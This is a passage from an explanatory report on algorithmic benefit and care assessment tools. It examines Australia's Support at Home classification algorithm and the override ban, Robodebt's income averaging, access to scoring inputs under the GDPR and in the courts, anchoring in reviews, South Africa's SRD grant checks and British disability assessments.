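Australia's Support at Home programme uses a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. It includes 11 validated clinical tests, which assessors use as needed, for example to measure mobility or screen for dementia. According to My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can complete home support assessments, but comprehensive assessments require a clinical assessor.

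Internal papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation. The algorithm first identifies what the person can and can't do. It then accounts for how well her present help meets those needs. The last layer adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a weight.

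The second layer makes the result sensitive to facts about other people, such as the partner who moved out in the NDIS example. Suppose a woman's daughter cooks for her every evening but will stop when she starts a new job next month. If the assessor records the meals as a need that somebody already meets, the woman may get a lower class than she will soon need.

A separate algorithm determines how urgently each person needs the funding, so someone can get a good result from one algorithm and a bad result from the other. SBS reported on a man of almost 92 who was assigned a Level 7 package worth A$58,000 a year, more than his family had expected, and then learned that he would wait ten months for it.

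The accuracy of the classes is hard to judge. According to a commentary in the Hindustan Times, the ideal way to build such a tool is to check whether people at each level later do well with the services they get. There is no public evidence that the developers did this. Experts instead used the answers on the form to estimate how much support a person would need. An error of one level can make a difference of roughly A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

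In case staff asked how it knew the algorithm would be right without clinical judgment, the department prepared the answer that the algorithm rested on data from over 22,000 assessments. Assessors had collected the data in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, and the consulting firm Taylor Fry had reviewed them for the department. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It treated whether the system could replace the human as outside its scope, and it advised running any such system for a period without direct effects on funding.

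The 22,000 pilot assessments also provided little data on some of the conditions that complicate care. Assessors used the depression scale and each of two incontinence scales in fewer than 3 percent of assessments, which gives at most about 660 results per scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests. But assessors also made very little use of the cognition tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them.

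According to EconoTimes, the department says that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm between the tool's pilot and its use for payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

### Who may depart from the result

Assessors expected to make the final decision, and a May 2025 guide told them they could accept or adjust the tool's result (HelloCare, 2025). But a Senate inquiry later heard that the government had decided to remove their power to override the tool in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guide (The Medical Republic). The Ombudsman said the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created (quoted in Orange City Life).

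The rule that took effect on 1 November 2025 still allows some overrides. Under the department's guidance, assessors can depart from the algorithm's result to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. If they recommend ongoing support at home, they must accept the level the algorithm produces. The guidance says they should not move someone from Level 3 to Level 4, for example, because the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and allow no other classification. Assessors still help write the person's support plan and can approve some services, as Social Mag reports, but only within the limits the result sets.

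The software still had an override button. Assessors who used it to change a home support level would see a prompt for a reason, and the department planned to monitor overrides through its contracts with assessment organisations. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" to assessors who broke the rule against overrides while the system was new.

Since then, the government has offered a series of partial remedies.

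| Date | Step | Could the assessor change the level herself? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | The opposition introduced a bill to restore the override | Yes, if parliament passed it |
| June 2026 | The department announced a new way to edit a finished assessment | Only by changing the answers |
| July 2026 | The department announced that assessors could refer wrong results to it | No |
| 16 October 2026 | The government announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, expected in January 2027 | No |
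| 26 October 2026 | The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision | Yes, if parliament changed the law |
| 26 November 2026 | A Senate committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms | Yes, if parliament changed the law |

HelloCare (2026) describes the opposition's bill. The Ombudsman doubted that the July referral procedure was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. The Senate committee recommended a human override (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed*, 2026) and wanted it available at the point of assessment (HeadTopics, *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). None of this had changed the basic rule by the end of November 2026. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of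 2027.

The wording of any new exception will strongly affect which results officials can change. The industry body Ageing Australia welcomed a government plan to allow human intervention when a result is "clearly incorrect". The Ombudsman proposed a broader test, under which an official could substitute a decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. If the lunchtime code for the man with 11 points was a mistake, someone can correct it. But if it was a defensible reading of an ambiguous answer, he is in the class that the tool's rules prescribe, and an official might struggle to call that clearly incorrect, though she could still think that 18 hours is clinically inappropriate for him.

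### A legal bar is not anchoring

If an Australian assessor believes a client needs Level 5 but records the algorithm's Level 4, the assessor's weight of advice is 1, which would normally suggest that the algorithm had fully persuaded her, even though she still thinks the level is too low. Every award matches the algorithm because the law requires assessors to record its result, so no psychological effect is needed to explain the match.

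If assessors were anchored by the algorithm's result, an agency could hide it until they had written down their own estimate to reduce this. In Australia, that would not change any award while the Rules forbid a different level. Perfect agreement between assessors and the algorithm is also not evidence that the algorithm is good, because assessors have no way to disagree on the form.

Anchoring could still affect the answers. According to HelloCare, the tool pre-fills some information from an earlier screening. If a telephone screener recorded that a man walks without help, an assessor who sees that entry may record his unsteady walk as a mild problem, when she would have recorded a serious one on a blank form. No published evidence shows how often this happens, but an agency could test it by leaving the fields blank for a random group of assessments.

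If parliament restores the override, the assessor will see a level before she decides whether to depart from it, so anchoring and default effects could then affect the end of the process too. Polish counsellors could override results but almost never did, so restoring the override may not lead many assessors to reconsider the level.

### Coding towards the right award

An assessor who can't change the level directly can still change the answers that determine it. In the invented example, she would be tempted to record a 2 for eating instead of a 1, because that gives the man 14 more hours. She might not consider this dishonest, since she knows he needs the hours and the sandwich was easy to eat.

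The government's defence of the tool depends on assessors putting their judgment into the answers. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, quotes the minister, Sam Rae, telling parliament that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" in the tool first. That is reasonable if it means recording the person's condition carefully. But if an assessor's opinion counts only through the answers, she has a reason to choose answers for their effect on the level the tool assigns.

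The new editing function may strengthen that incentive. Assessors need a way to correct mistakes, such as a wrong mobility score. But if they can reopen an assessment after seeing a disappointing level, the record may not show whether they fixed an error or changed an answer to reach a better level. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports an expert's criticism that the function avoids the deeper questions about the tool, and HelloCare (2026) calls it a modest administrative fix.

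There is little direct evidence that home care assessors do this. The closest parallel is the Polish counsellors who steered homeless people into the third profile. Australian assessors would usually have less to gain from a low level than the counsellors had from that profile, so any steering could well go in a different direction.

To steer a result, an assessor also needs some idea of where the cut-offs lie. The Rules did not include the weights in the third layer, which made precise steering difficult, though an assessor who completes several hundred forms could learn a good deal from the results. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce individual results. Publication helps families find errors, though it could also help assessors steer.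 The benefit to families seems much larger, because they cannot challenge a secret calculation at all.

An agency could look for steering in its own data. If assessors nudge people over cut-offs, unusually many totals will fall just above each cut-off and unusually few just below it. This pattern would not show that the awards were wrong, since the assessors might be correcting a bad tool. To check whether the awards were right, the agency could have a second assessor reassess a random sample of people near the cut-offs without knowing the first result.

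### The case for a fixed tool

The best argument for these tools is that human assessors are inconsistent. One nurse may give a man 20 hours of care when another would give him 35, and he cannot choose which one visits. The federal agency in the Arkansas case rejected professional discretion as subjective, and the Australian department says its algorithm ensures that people with similar needs get similar funding.

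A fixed formula always turns the same codes into the same class, but two assessors may give the same person different codes. Near a cut-off, a small difference in the codes leads to a large difference in the award. To test consistency, an agency has to send two assessors to the same people and compare the final levels.

A tool can make awards more consistent and still make them less accurate for some people. To take invented numbers, suppose nurses' awards are typically off by 6 hours, too high as often as too low, for an average squared error of 36. A fixed tool is typically off by only 3 hours, for a squared error of 9, so most people are better off with it. But for people with a need that the questions miss, the tool's awards are also 8 hours too low on average. Their average squared error is 8² + 3², or 73, about twice the nurses' figure. Any tool that ignores an important need will leave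 some group in this position, and more consistent coding won't help them.

An override could help that group if assessors can recognise who is in it. They seem better placed to do so than the SNAP caseworkers with the chatbot because, like the call workers in Allegheny County, they have information that the algorithm lacks. They meet the person and may notice things the form doesn't ask about. If the department kept records of adjustments from the period when its guidance allowed them, it could check how often assessors changed the result and whether later reassessments supported those changes.

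The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also credits the tool with shorter queues. Its *Priority aged care support for Australians with MND* reports that the median wait for an assessment fell from a peak of around ten months to under one month. The Australian National Audit Office reports an average wait of 53.5 days as of October 2025, which is not directly comparable because a few very long waits can raise an average well above the median. The department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to assessment organisations in December 2024, so more assessors, or better organised ones, could explain much of the improvement. A standard questionnaire might also save time, but there is no obvious reason why forbidding overrides would shorten the wait for an assessment.

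Budget control is a more serious reason for the ban. A government can forecast its spending more easily if it knows how many people will be at each level, and assessors who meet struggling families will probably override the tool upward more often than downward. But the likely cost can be estimated. HeadTopics puts the number of people on ongoing packages on 30 June 2026 at more than 390,000. If assessors raised 5 percent of them by one level, at A$5,300 to A$20,000 each, the annual cost would be roughly A$100 million to A$390 million.

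That is a lot of money, though the same outlet reports an MP's claim that the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Rae blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity. The 5 percent is an assumption, and overrides might become more common as families learned to ask for them. The government could respond by capping overrides or requiring a second signature. It already limits spending through the queue, where more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help.

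## Seeing and correcting the data behind a score

An older Australian whose home support level is too low can't get her assessor to override it, but she may be able to show that one of the answers used to calculate it is wrong. Even where officials can override a score, correcting an input is often easier than arguing about the result, because the official can accept that the input was wrong without rejecting the software's method.

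Correction helps only when the record is wrong, though. In the NDIS example, if the record still lists the woman's former partner as a live-in carer, she can ask the agency to remove him. But if the record is accurate and the delegate stayed too close to the A$60,000 package, she has no false entry to correct.

### What a person can contest

| What may be wrong | Example | Usually open to challenge? |
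|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact | The file lists a partner who has moved out | Yes, with a document |
| An assessor's coding | "Eats without help" for a man who can't cut up his food | Sometimes, through a new assessment |
| A match to the wrong person or period | A namesake's wages, or wages from before the claim | Yes, but the claimant may have to disprove the match |
| A proxy, a fact that stands in for something harder to measure | Few doctor's visits as a sign of good health | Rarely, unless the agency accepts other proof |
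| A weight | How much a daughter's help reduces the hours | Rarely, and mostly in court |
| A cut-off | 12 points for the higher class | Rarely, and mostly in court |

Recorded facts and matches are the easiest to challenge because a document can often show whether they are right. A proxy can mislead even when the record is accurate. If a seriously ill woman's Medicaid claims data correctly show few doctor's visits, she has no error to correct, so she needs a rule that lets her send other evidence.

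Weights and cut-offs apply to everyone, and an agency will seldom change one because a single claimant complains. A claimant who thinks the 12-point threshold is too high usually has to challenge the rule itself.

### When the input is somebody's opinion

An assessor's coding can look like a fact once it is in the computer. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared two records that child protection caseworkers in Washington State had made of the same families. One was a standard form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, on which caseworkers rated risks from 0 (none) to 5 (high). The other was their written notes, which earlier researchers had coded for 2,000 cases. More than 30 states have adopted the form, and later algorithms have reused its data.

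The notes and the form often disagreed. Caseworkers had marked "no risk" on the form for that item in 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 22.6 percent where they described a lack of basic resources. The mismatch mostly went the other way on whether a child could protect herself. In 45 percent of cases where the notes indicated no such risk, the form rated it moderate or higher.

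Saxena and colleagues point out that these percentages don't measure the form's accuracy, because the caseworker produced both records and either could be right. She might have rated sexual abuse as a high risk on the form because it had happened, then written in her notes that the child was now safe because the mother had acted to protect the child. The researchers who coded the notes also had to interpret them. Still, an algorithm that uses only the form wouldn't account for the mother's action.

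Caseworkers also used the form to rate how well parents cooperated with the agency. In the study's statistical model, each extra point of concern about the main caregiver's cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher overall risk rating by about 1.5. Because caseworkers gave both ratings, this doesn't show that uncooperative parents are more dangerous. A caseworker who found a father difficult may have rated him worse on other items too, and the cooperation ratings correlated strongly with ratings of parenting skills and nurturance.

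That father would have trouble correcting the rating because no document can prove that he was cooperative. He could add a statement to his file explaining that he missed a visit because he was working a night shift, but software that uses only the rating would still treat him as uncooperative.

### How correct figures produced false debts

Robodebt is the common name for a programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from early 2015 to late 2019, according to its successor, Services Australia. The department compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the department divided the employer's figure evenly across fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

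A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, so the average could be badly wrong even when the annual total was right. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight. The first A$100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents, so the payment reaches zero at earnings of A$1,100.

Suppose a man earns A$1,500 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims nothing. He then loses his job, truthfully reports no earnings for the other 13 fortnights, and receives A$6,500 in benefit. His employer reports the correct total, A$19,500, but lists him as employed all year. The software calculates:

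average income = 19,500 ÷ 26 = A$750 a fortnight

reduction in benefit = (750 − 100) × 0.5 = A$325 a fortnight

debt = 325 × 13 = A$4,225

He owes nothing, but with the 10 percent recovery fee that the department often added, his bill would be A$4,647.50. Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, faced a debt of this kind. According to an article on Austaxpolicy, a tax and welfare policy site, she had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit.

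Averaging can also work in a claimant's favour. Under the same simplified rules, a woman who earns nothing in one fortnight and A$200 in the next should lose A$50 of benefit. On an average of A$100 a fortnight, she loses nothing. But if she earns nothing and then A$2,000, she should lose one full payment of A$500. On an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, she loses A$450 twice, so the software would claim A$400 that she doesn't owe. The worst errors therefore affect people who move between no work and enough work to lose the benefit entirely, as casual workers and students often do.

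The economist Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the official inquiry into Robodebt, writes in the Austaxpolicy article that steady earnings were rare. Among people with some income, about 5 percent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and under 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. More than 80 percent of people whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

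### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department sometimes averaged people's income, but its officers looked for better evidence first. They could use legal powers to get payroll records from an employer, and guidelines allowed them to average if fortnightly figures were unavailable. Under the new online system, the department stopped asking employers and averaged automatically unless the claimant supplied the figures. It had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and now expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* by Richard Glenn (2017), then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Centrelink was the department's benefits programme.

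Officers had once made further inquiries when a payslip was missing, but now a missing payslip led to a debt. People at first had 21 days to respond, with extensions if they asked, and their earnings could date from as far back as 2010. When the system launched, the department advised people on its website to keep employment records for only six months.

Even people who responded could end up with a debt calculated from averaged income. A casual security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S accepted the tax office's annual figure online because it was correct. He did not realise that the software would spread it across fortnights in which he had earned nothing. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, many people clicked "Next" to find out how to contest a debt, without noticing that, under the wording on the screen, clicking counted as admitting they owed it.

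The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In passages reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, it found that the scheme wrongly treated unconfirmed employer data as enough to raise a debt, and that it was unreasonable to make people prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. The department's pilot had indicated that 60 percent of planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

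Glenn had been much less critical in 2017, when he concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision. That is true only in the sense that the software's arithmetic was correct. The Commission later found that two departments had deceived his office and concealed information about the scheme's legality. His overall conclusion therefore deserves less weight than his case studies, most of which his office checked with the department.

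### From a wrong input to a new decision

A successful correction has five steps. The person learns that the agency used a score, sees its inputs, and gets any errors in them corrected. The agency then recomputes the score and makes a new decision. The complaints to the Ombudsman include failures at every step, although people who complained probably got worse service than most.

Notice can fail because a letter goes to the wrong place. While Ms B was overseas, the department sent her letters to her parents' house, where she had not lived for years. It sent Ms G's to an online account she had set up only for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. She found the debt notice a few days before giving birth, and the department referred the debt to a collection agency before she had dealt with it. The debt later fell from A$2,914.20 to A$610.07 on the evidence of payslips. Even people who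 read their letters in time often did not learn that the department might average their income, so they didn't know what to look for.

Access to the data is inadequate when nobody can explain how the inputs led to the result. Mr J phoned to ask about a debt of A$92.28. During the first call, which lasted more than 47 minutes, a staff member told him that there seemed to be an error and he didn't need to do anything. A second call didn't settle the matter, and he then received a letter demanding payment. After a third call, he went to a service centre, where he says the website kept crashing. The department removed the debt after he told it his earnings, and later acknowledged that its officers had been unable to explain the calculation.

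Whether people can correct their data depends on what evidence the agency accepts. Mr S no longer had payslips, and his employer had gone out of business. He says Centrelink told him it would not accept bank statements, although the department's policy was to accept them when people had no better evidence. His debt of A$3,777.43 was reduced to zero after he supplied more information about his income. Someone whose bank charged for old statements, or who had been paid in cash, might have given up.

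Recomputing a score won't correct an error in the data if the software uses the same data again. Ms D asked for a reassessment because she suspected the department had averaged her income. She says she learned by text message at 2 a.m. the next morning that it had upheld the debt. She handed in her payslips six days after her request and then had to ask for another review. A specialist used the payslips to reduce the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21. Even when the official's file is right, the software may use different data, as with the false zeros in Allegheny County, so somebody has to check what the software used.

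Making a new decision is the easiest step to forget, because the agency may think it has finished once it has the right information. Ms H's tax record wrongly suggested that she had worked for one business for a whole year. She told the department that she had left in November 2010, and she uploaded bank statements and a contract. An officer still decided that she had worked there all year. A debt collector demanded A$5,874.53, and she says another officer told her she could do nothing without payslips and a separation certificate.

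The department already knew when she had left the business, because it had contacted the business in December 2010 and recorded the date. It cancelled the debt 11 weeks after she uploaded her evidence. A Centrelink whistle-blower quoted by Self Employed Australia alleged that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or employers had provided earlier. If so, correcting Ms H's record could not have helped until someone was allowed to read it.

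The same thing could happen in the NDIS example without any such ban. One team might delete the woman's former partner from her record without the delegate who signed her plan ever hearing about it. She would then keep the old budget until her next review, despite the corrected record. An agency could prevent this by automatically recomputing the result whenever an input is corrected and sending the new result to an official. It should warn people beforehand that a correction can also lower their award. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff not recover a disputed debt while it is under review, unless the law expressly allows it. Following that recommendation would at least have kept a debt collector from pursuing Ms H.

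### Legal routes to the inputs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get a copy of the personal data an organisation processes about them and to have inaccurate data corrected. The first copy is normally free, and the organisation usually has a month to respond. A claimant can use these rights to find out that her file lists a carer who has left, or wages that belong to somebody else. The rights are less useful against an opinion. The father in the Washington example could ask to add a statement to an incomplete record, but he could not replace the caseworker's rating with his own. Correcting the data also doesn't automatically reopen the benefit decision, so a claimant should ask for that as well and keep track of the appeal deadline.

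A person can see the data behind a score without learning how the software used them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that assessed her gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

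The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. The man who lost 14 hours of care in the earlier example could be told, "If your code for eating had been 2 instead of 1, you would have received 32 hours." He would then know which answer to contest, but not whether the cut-off was sensible.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, which the GDPR restricts, so an agency may argue that it does not apply when an official makes the decision. Enforcing such a right can also take a long time. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company owed the woman better information, but she was still trying to get it when the EU court ruled more than five years later.

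In the United States, claimants have relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before a state takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. After many budgets fell, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action that began in 2012, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the state's notices did not adequately explain the reductions. The trial judge ruled in 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process.

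This case let claimants challenge the formula's weights, which ordinary data correction rarely allows. Their experts examined how the state had built the formula and found serious problems with its data and statistics. But a claimant can't easily repeat this alone, because it took lawyers, experts and years of litigation. The argument is also strongest for people who already receive a benefit and are about to lose some of it.

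In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of a program called BOSCO. Electricity suppliers use this government program to check whether households qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio had asked for the code after finding signs that BOSCO was rejecting some eligible people, but the government refused, citing intellectual property and security.

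Source code would be little help to a widow who only wants to know why BOSCO rejected her, because it contains none of her data and she probably can't read it. She would do better to ask for the data it used about her and an explanation. But a programmer can compare the code with the law and may find a mistake that affects every widow in her position. Correcting it could help thousands of people who never complained, provided that the government also reopens their old decisions.

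### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Agencies such as Poland's labour ministry and the DWP argue that people who know how a score works could game it. The risk is real when an input depends on what claimants say about themselves. A man who knows that 12 points will bring him 32 hours of care has a reason to say he can't wash himself, even if he can.

The objection is weaker for most of what a claimant needs to see. The man with the false A$4,225 debt could not have cheated by learning that the software had averaged his wages, since the tax office had his annual total and his payslips would show when he earned it. A woman who learns that a live-in carer reduces her budget could deny having one, but the agency can check who lives with her. Reading BOSCO's code would show whether the programmers had followed the eligibility rules, but those rules are already public, so a dishonest applicant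 would learn little from the code about whom to impersonate or what income to declare.

Agencies have a better case for keeping a fraud model's criteria secret than for withholding criteria that published rules already list. But once an agency proposes to stop someone's payments, it should tell that person which facts it is relying on. If the £900 in a woman's account is a loan her sister repaid, she can explain that without knowing how much weight the model gave it.

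Independent experts can examine the rest without full publication. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the protected information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australian agencies let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. Either arrangement could catch errors in a tool, but a claimant would still need to see her own inputs, because an outside expert would not know, for example, that her partner has moved out.

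Secrecy may not prevent much gaming, since advisers, like experienced assessors, can learn from past results which answers affect the score. People without an adviser would then know less about the scoring than the people the agency worries will game it, and would be less likely to notice a mistake in their own file.

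## When the agency reviews its own decision

A claimant who finds a mistake in her file, or whose file is correct but whose award is too low, usually has to go back to the agency that made the decision. The agency will offer her a review, but officials use "review" for several kinds of work, some of which involve no new judgment about the person.

### Rerunning, checking and reassessing

Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis asks for a review of the A$70,000 budget that the NDIS delegate approved, and the reviewer reruns the calculation. The software would produce A$60,000 again because it would use the same record, and the reviewer might take this as confirmation that A$70,000 is already generous. A rerun catches only technical faults, such as a database query that failed the first time.

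The reviewer could instead check the file for mistakes. If the record still listed the former partner as a live-in carer, removing him from it could increase the package. But if the delegate's only mistake was giving the therapist's letter too little weight, the score and the budget would not change.

Or the reviewer could assess the woman again, by phoning her or the therapist to ask what happens at night and working out what the help would cost. This takes far longer than a rerun, but only this kind of review could correct a delegate who stayed too close to the package. The woman may not be able to tell which of the three kinds of review she got, since after any of them she could receive a letter saying that the agency has looked again and not changed its decision.

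### The first decision as a second anchor

Even a reviewer who reassesses the woman has more figures in front of her than the delegate had. The file now contains the A$60,000 package, the A$70,000 decision and the delegate's reasons. Suppose the reviewer would have set A$90,000 on the evidence alone, but gives the earlier decision a weight of one-half. She awards A$80,000. The delegate, who would also have set A$90,000 alone, had given the package a weight of two-thirds, so the package still influences the new award:

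package's weight in the reviewed award = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

Hiding the package from reviewers would not prevent this, because the delegate's figure already reflects it. If the reviewer sees both figures, she may also think that an algorithm and an experienced colleague reached similar answers independently, when the colleague reached A$70,000 only by moving towards the algorithm's figure.

It is reasonable for a reviewer to defer somewhat to the first official, particularly if she met the claimant and the reviewer has not. But default effects apply to reviewers too, since changing a decision means explaining why a colleague was wrong. The first official's written reasons may also encourage selective recall, because they draw attention to the facts that support her figure.

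An agency could test directly whether the first decision sways its reviewers by showing it to some and withholding it from others, using the same files. No welfare agency appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from Dutch breast screening, where two radiologists read each scan. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared pairs whose second reader could see the first reader's verdict with pairs whose second reader could not. The blinded pairs referred more women for further tests and caught a larger share of the cancers. Part of that difference may come from how the pairs settled their disagreements.

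An experiment with fingerprint examiners suggests the same. In 2006, Dror and colleagues gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier, and falsely told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called them a match. But the sample was very small, and being told about a famous mistake is a much stronger hint than seeing a colleague's signature on a benefit decision.

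### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

Appeals over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant left almost no room for a new assessment. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults without enough to live on. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people whose income is below R624 a month. The judgment by Twala (2025), in the Gauteng High Court, sets out the regulations and how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) applied them.

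Under regulation 2(3), SASSA could test an applicant's means with a declaration, a screening questionnaire and a "proxy means test". For the proxy test, SASSA searched government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, for signs of income or other support. It also asked the applicant's bank how much money had come in that month, and refused the grant if deposits exceeded R624.

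A hypothetical applicant receives R900 from her brother in March for their mother's funeral. She passes the money to the undertaker and has nothing left. The bank correctly reports R900, and SASSA counts it as her income. The application form had a question about how much money she had received in the last month, including gifts, but no way to upload an invoice or other proof of what the money was for.

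She could appeal online within 90 days. The appeal went to an "Independent Tribunal" whose members the minister appointed, so on paper SASSA was not simply reviewing itself. But regulation 6(c) barred her from submitting any evidence or information that she had not given SASSA when she applied. She would have had to explain the bank's result in her application, before she knew what it was. The tribunal members could rerun the check or look for a mistake in the file, but neither would help her, because the R900 was real and they could not receive her explanation for it.

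Many entries in the databases were also out of date. People stayed on the unemployment insurance or student aid database after their payments had ended, and both sides in the case accepted that the data were unreliable. The challengers, a think tank called the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, cited a 2021 report by university researchers and a National Treasury team suggesting that the checks were wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate assumed unemployment data one to two years old, and the eligibility rules have changed since.

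According to Roberts (2026), the challengers said at a later hearing that 99 percent of appeals failed and that the databases had an error rate of 33 percent. These are a litigant's figures, not findings by a court. If they are roughly right, anchoring is not needed to explain them. A tribunal member who had not seen the earlier result would probably reach it too, given the same bank figure and no explanation. The low success rate is better evidence that the appeal was too narrow to find the errors than that the people deciding it were biased.

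A widely quoted fall in successful applicants is weaker evidence against the automated checks. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) calls the fall drastic and links it to the digital process. Approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. But applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million in the same month, so the share approved stayed at 69 percent. Most of the fall therefore came before any check, among people who did not apply. The new regulations had lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and required people to apply online.

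### What the High Court decided, and the appeal

On 23 January 2025, Twala declared the database and bank checks unconstitutional and invalid. He found it incomprehensible that the government kept using databases it knew to be inaccurate, and absurd that it expected poor applicants to keep state records up to date. He called the bank check a "blunt instrument", a phrase he attributed to SASSA's own reports. He concluded that the government was using the checks to exclude eligible people and save money. The government said that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and mistaken payments.

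He then narrowed the meaning of income to money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. "Financial support" counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it. The brother's R900 meets neither condition. Under this reading, the bank check measured the wrong thing, so even an accurate bank report could lead to an unlawful refusal.

Twala's ruling on appeals struck out the word "not" from Regulation 6(c), which had said that an appellant "may not" submit new evidence. The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing with a fresh decision on the merits. His order doesn't go that far. It lets the woman send the undertaker's invoice, but doesn't require anyone to phone her or do more with the invoice than add it to the file.

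The National Treasury tried to use the concession to save the automated checks. It argued that a wide appeal would correct any mistaken exclusion, including those where the bank's information conflicted with the databases. Twala replied that the delay between application and appeal would be too long for the people concerned. This seems right for a grant that buys food, because even if the woman wins her appeal in June and is paid for March, she has had to get through March without the money.

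The number of refusals further weakens the Treasury's argument. In March 2023, 14 million people applied. SASSA approved 8.3 million and refused the other 5.7 million. If one in ten of those refused had asked for a review, and an official had spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would have taken 190,000 hours, or nearly 1,300 people working full-time for a month. A government could pay for that, but it would be cheaper to stop using data that both sides agree are wrong and keep reviews for cases that depend on a person's circumstances.

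The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government warned that the High Court's orders could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. That figure is for expanding the grant, since Twala also told the government to raise the payment and the income limit. Letting people explain a bank deposit on appeal would cost much less. The judges asked whether the online system shuts out people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and reserved their decision.

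They had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so Twala's ruling did not by itself give applicants a wider appeal in the meantime. The part of his ruling on new evidence may be the most likely to survive, since the government conceded that point in the High Court.

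### British disability benefits

Britain's disability and incapacity benefits raise the same problem without any machine learning. For Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability, a health professional working for a contractor assesses the claimant and recommends points for each activity on a list. A DWP official then decides the claim. For daily living, a claimant needs eight points to get the standard rate and 12 to get the enhanced rate.

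In an invented case, an assessor gives a woman with epilepsy 2 points for cooking because she uses a special pan guard, and 4 points for other activities. Her total is 6, so she gets nothing for daily living. If she can't cook safely without somebody watching her, the rules give her 4 points for cooking and a total of 8, which is enough for an award. An official who only re-adds the points will get 6 again. One who checks the report might find a mention of a seizure in the kitchen that the assessor didn't count. If the assessor never asked about the kitchen, the official will learn only by asking that her sister stands beside her while she cooks.

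Officials deciding incapacity benefit claims were supposed to weigh the contractor's report with the other evidence. Malcolm Harrington, a professor of occupational health who reviewed the Work Capability Assessment for the government in 2010, found that they typically rubber-stamped the report. The officials had not met the claimants, and the reports came from people with medical training who had met them. The finding is old and describes a different test from PIP's, but it shows that a points total from a person can settle a case much as a computed one does.

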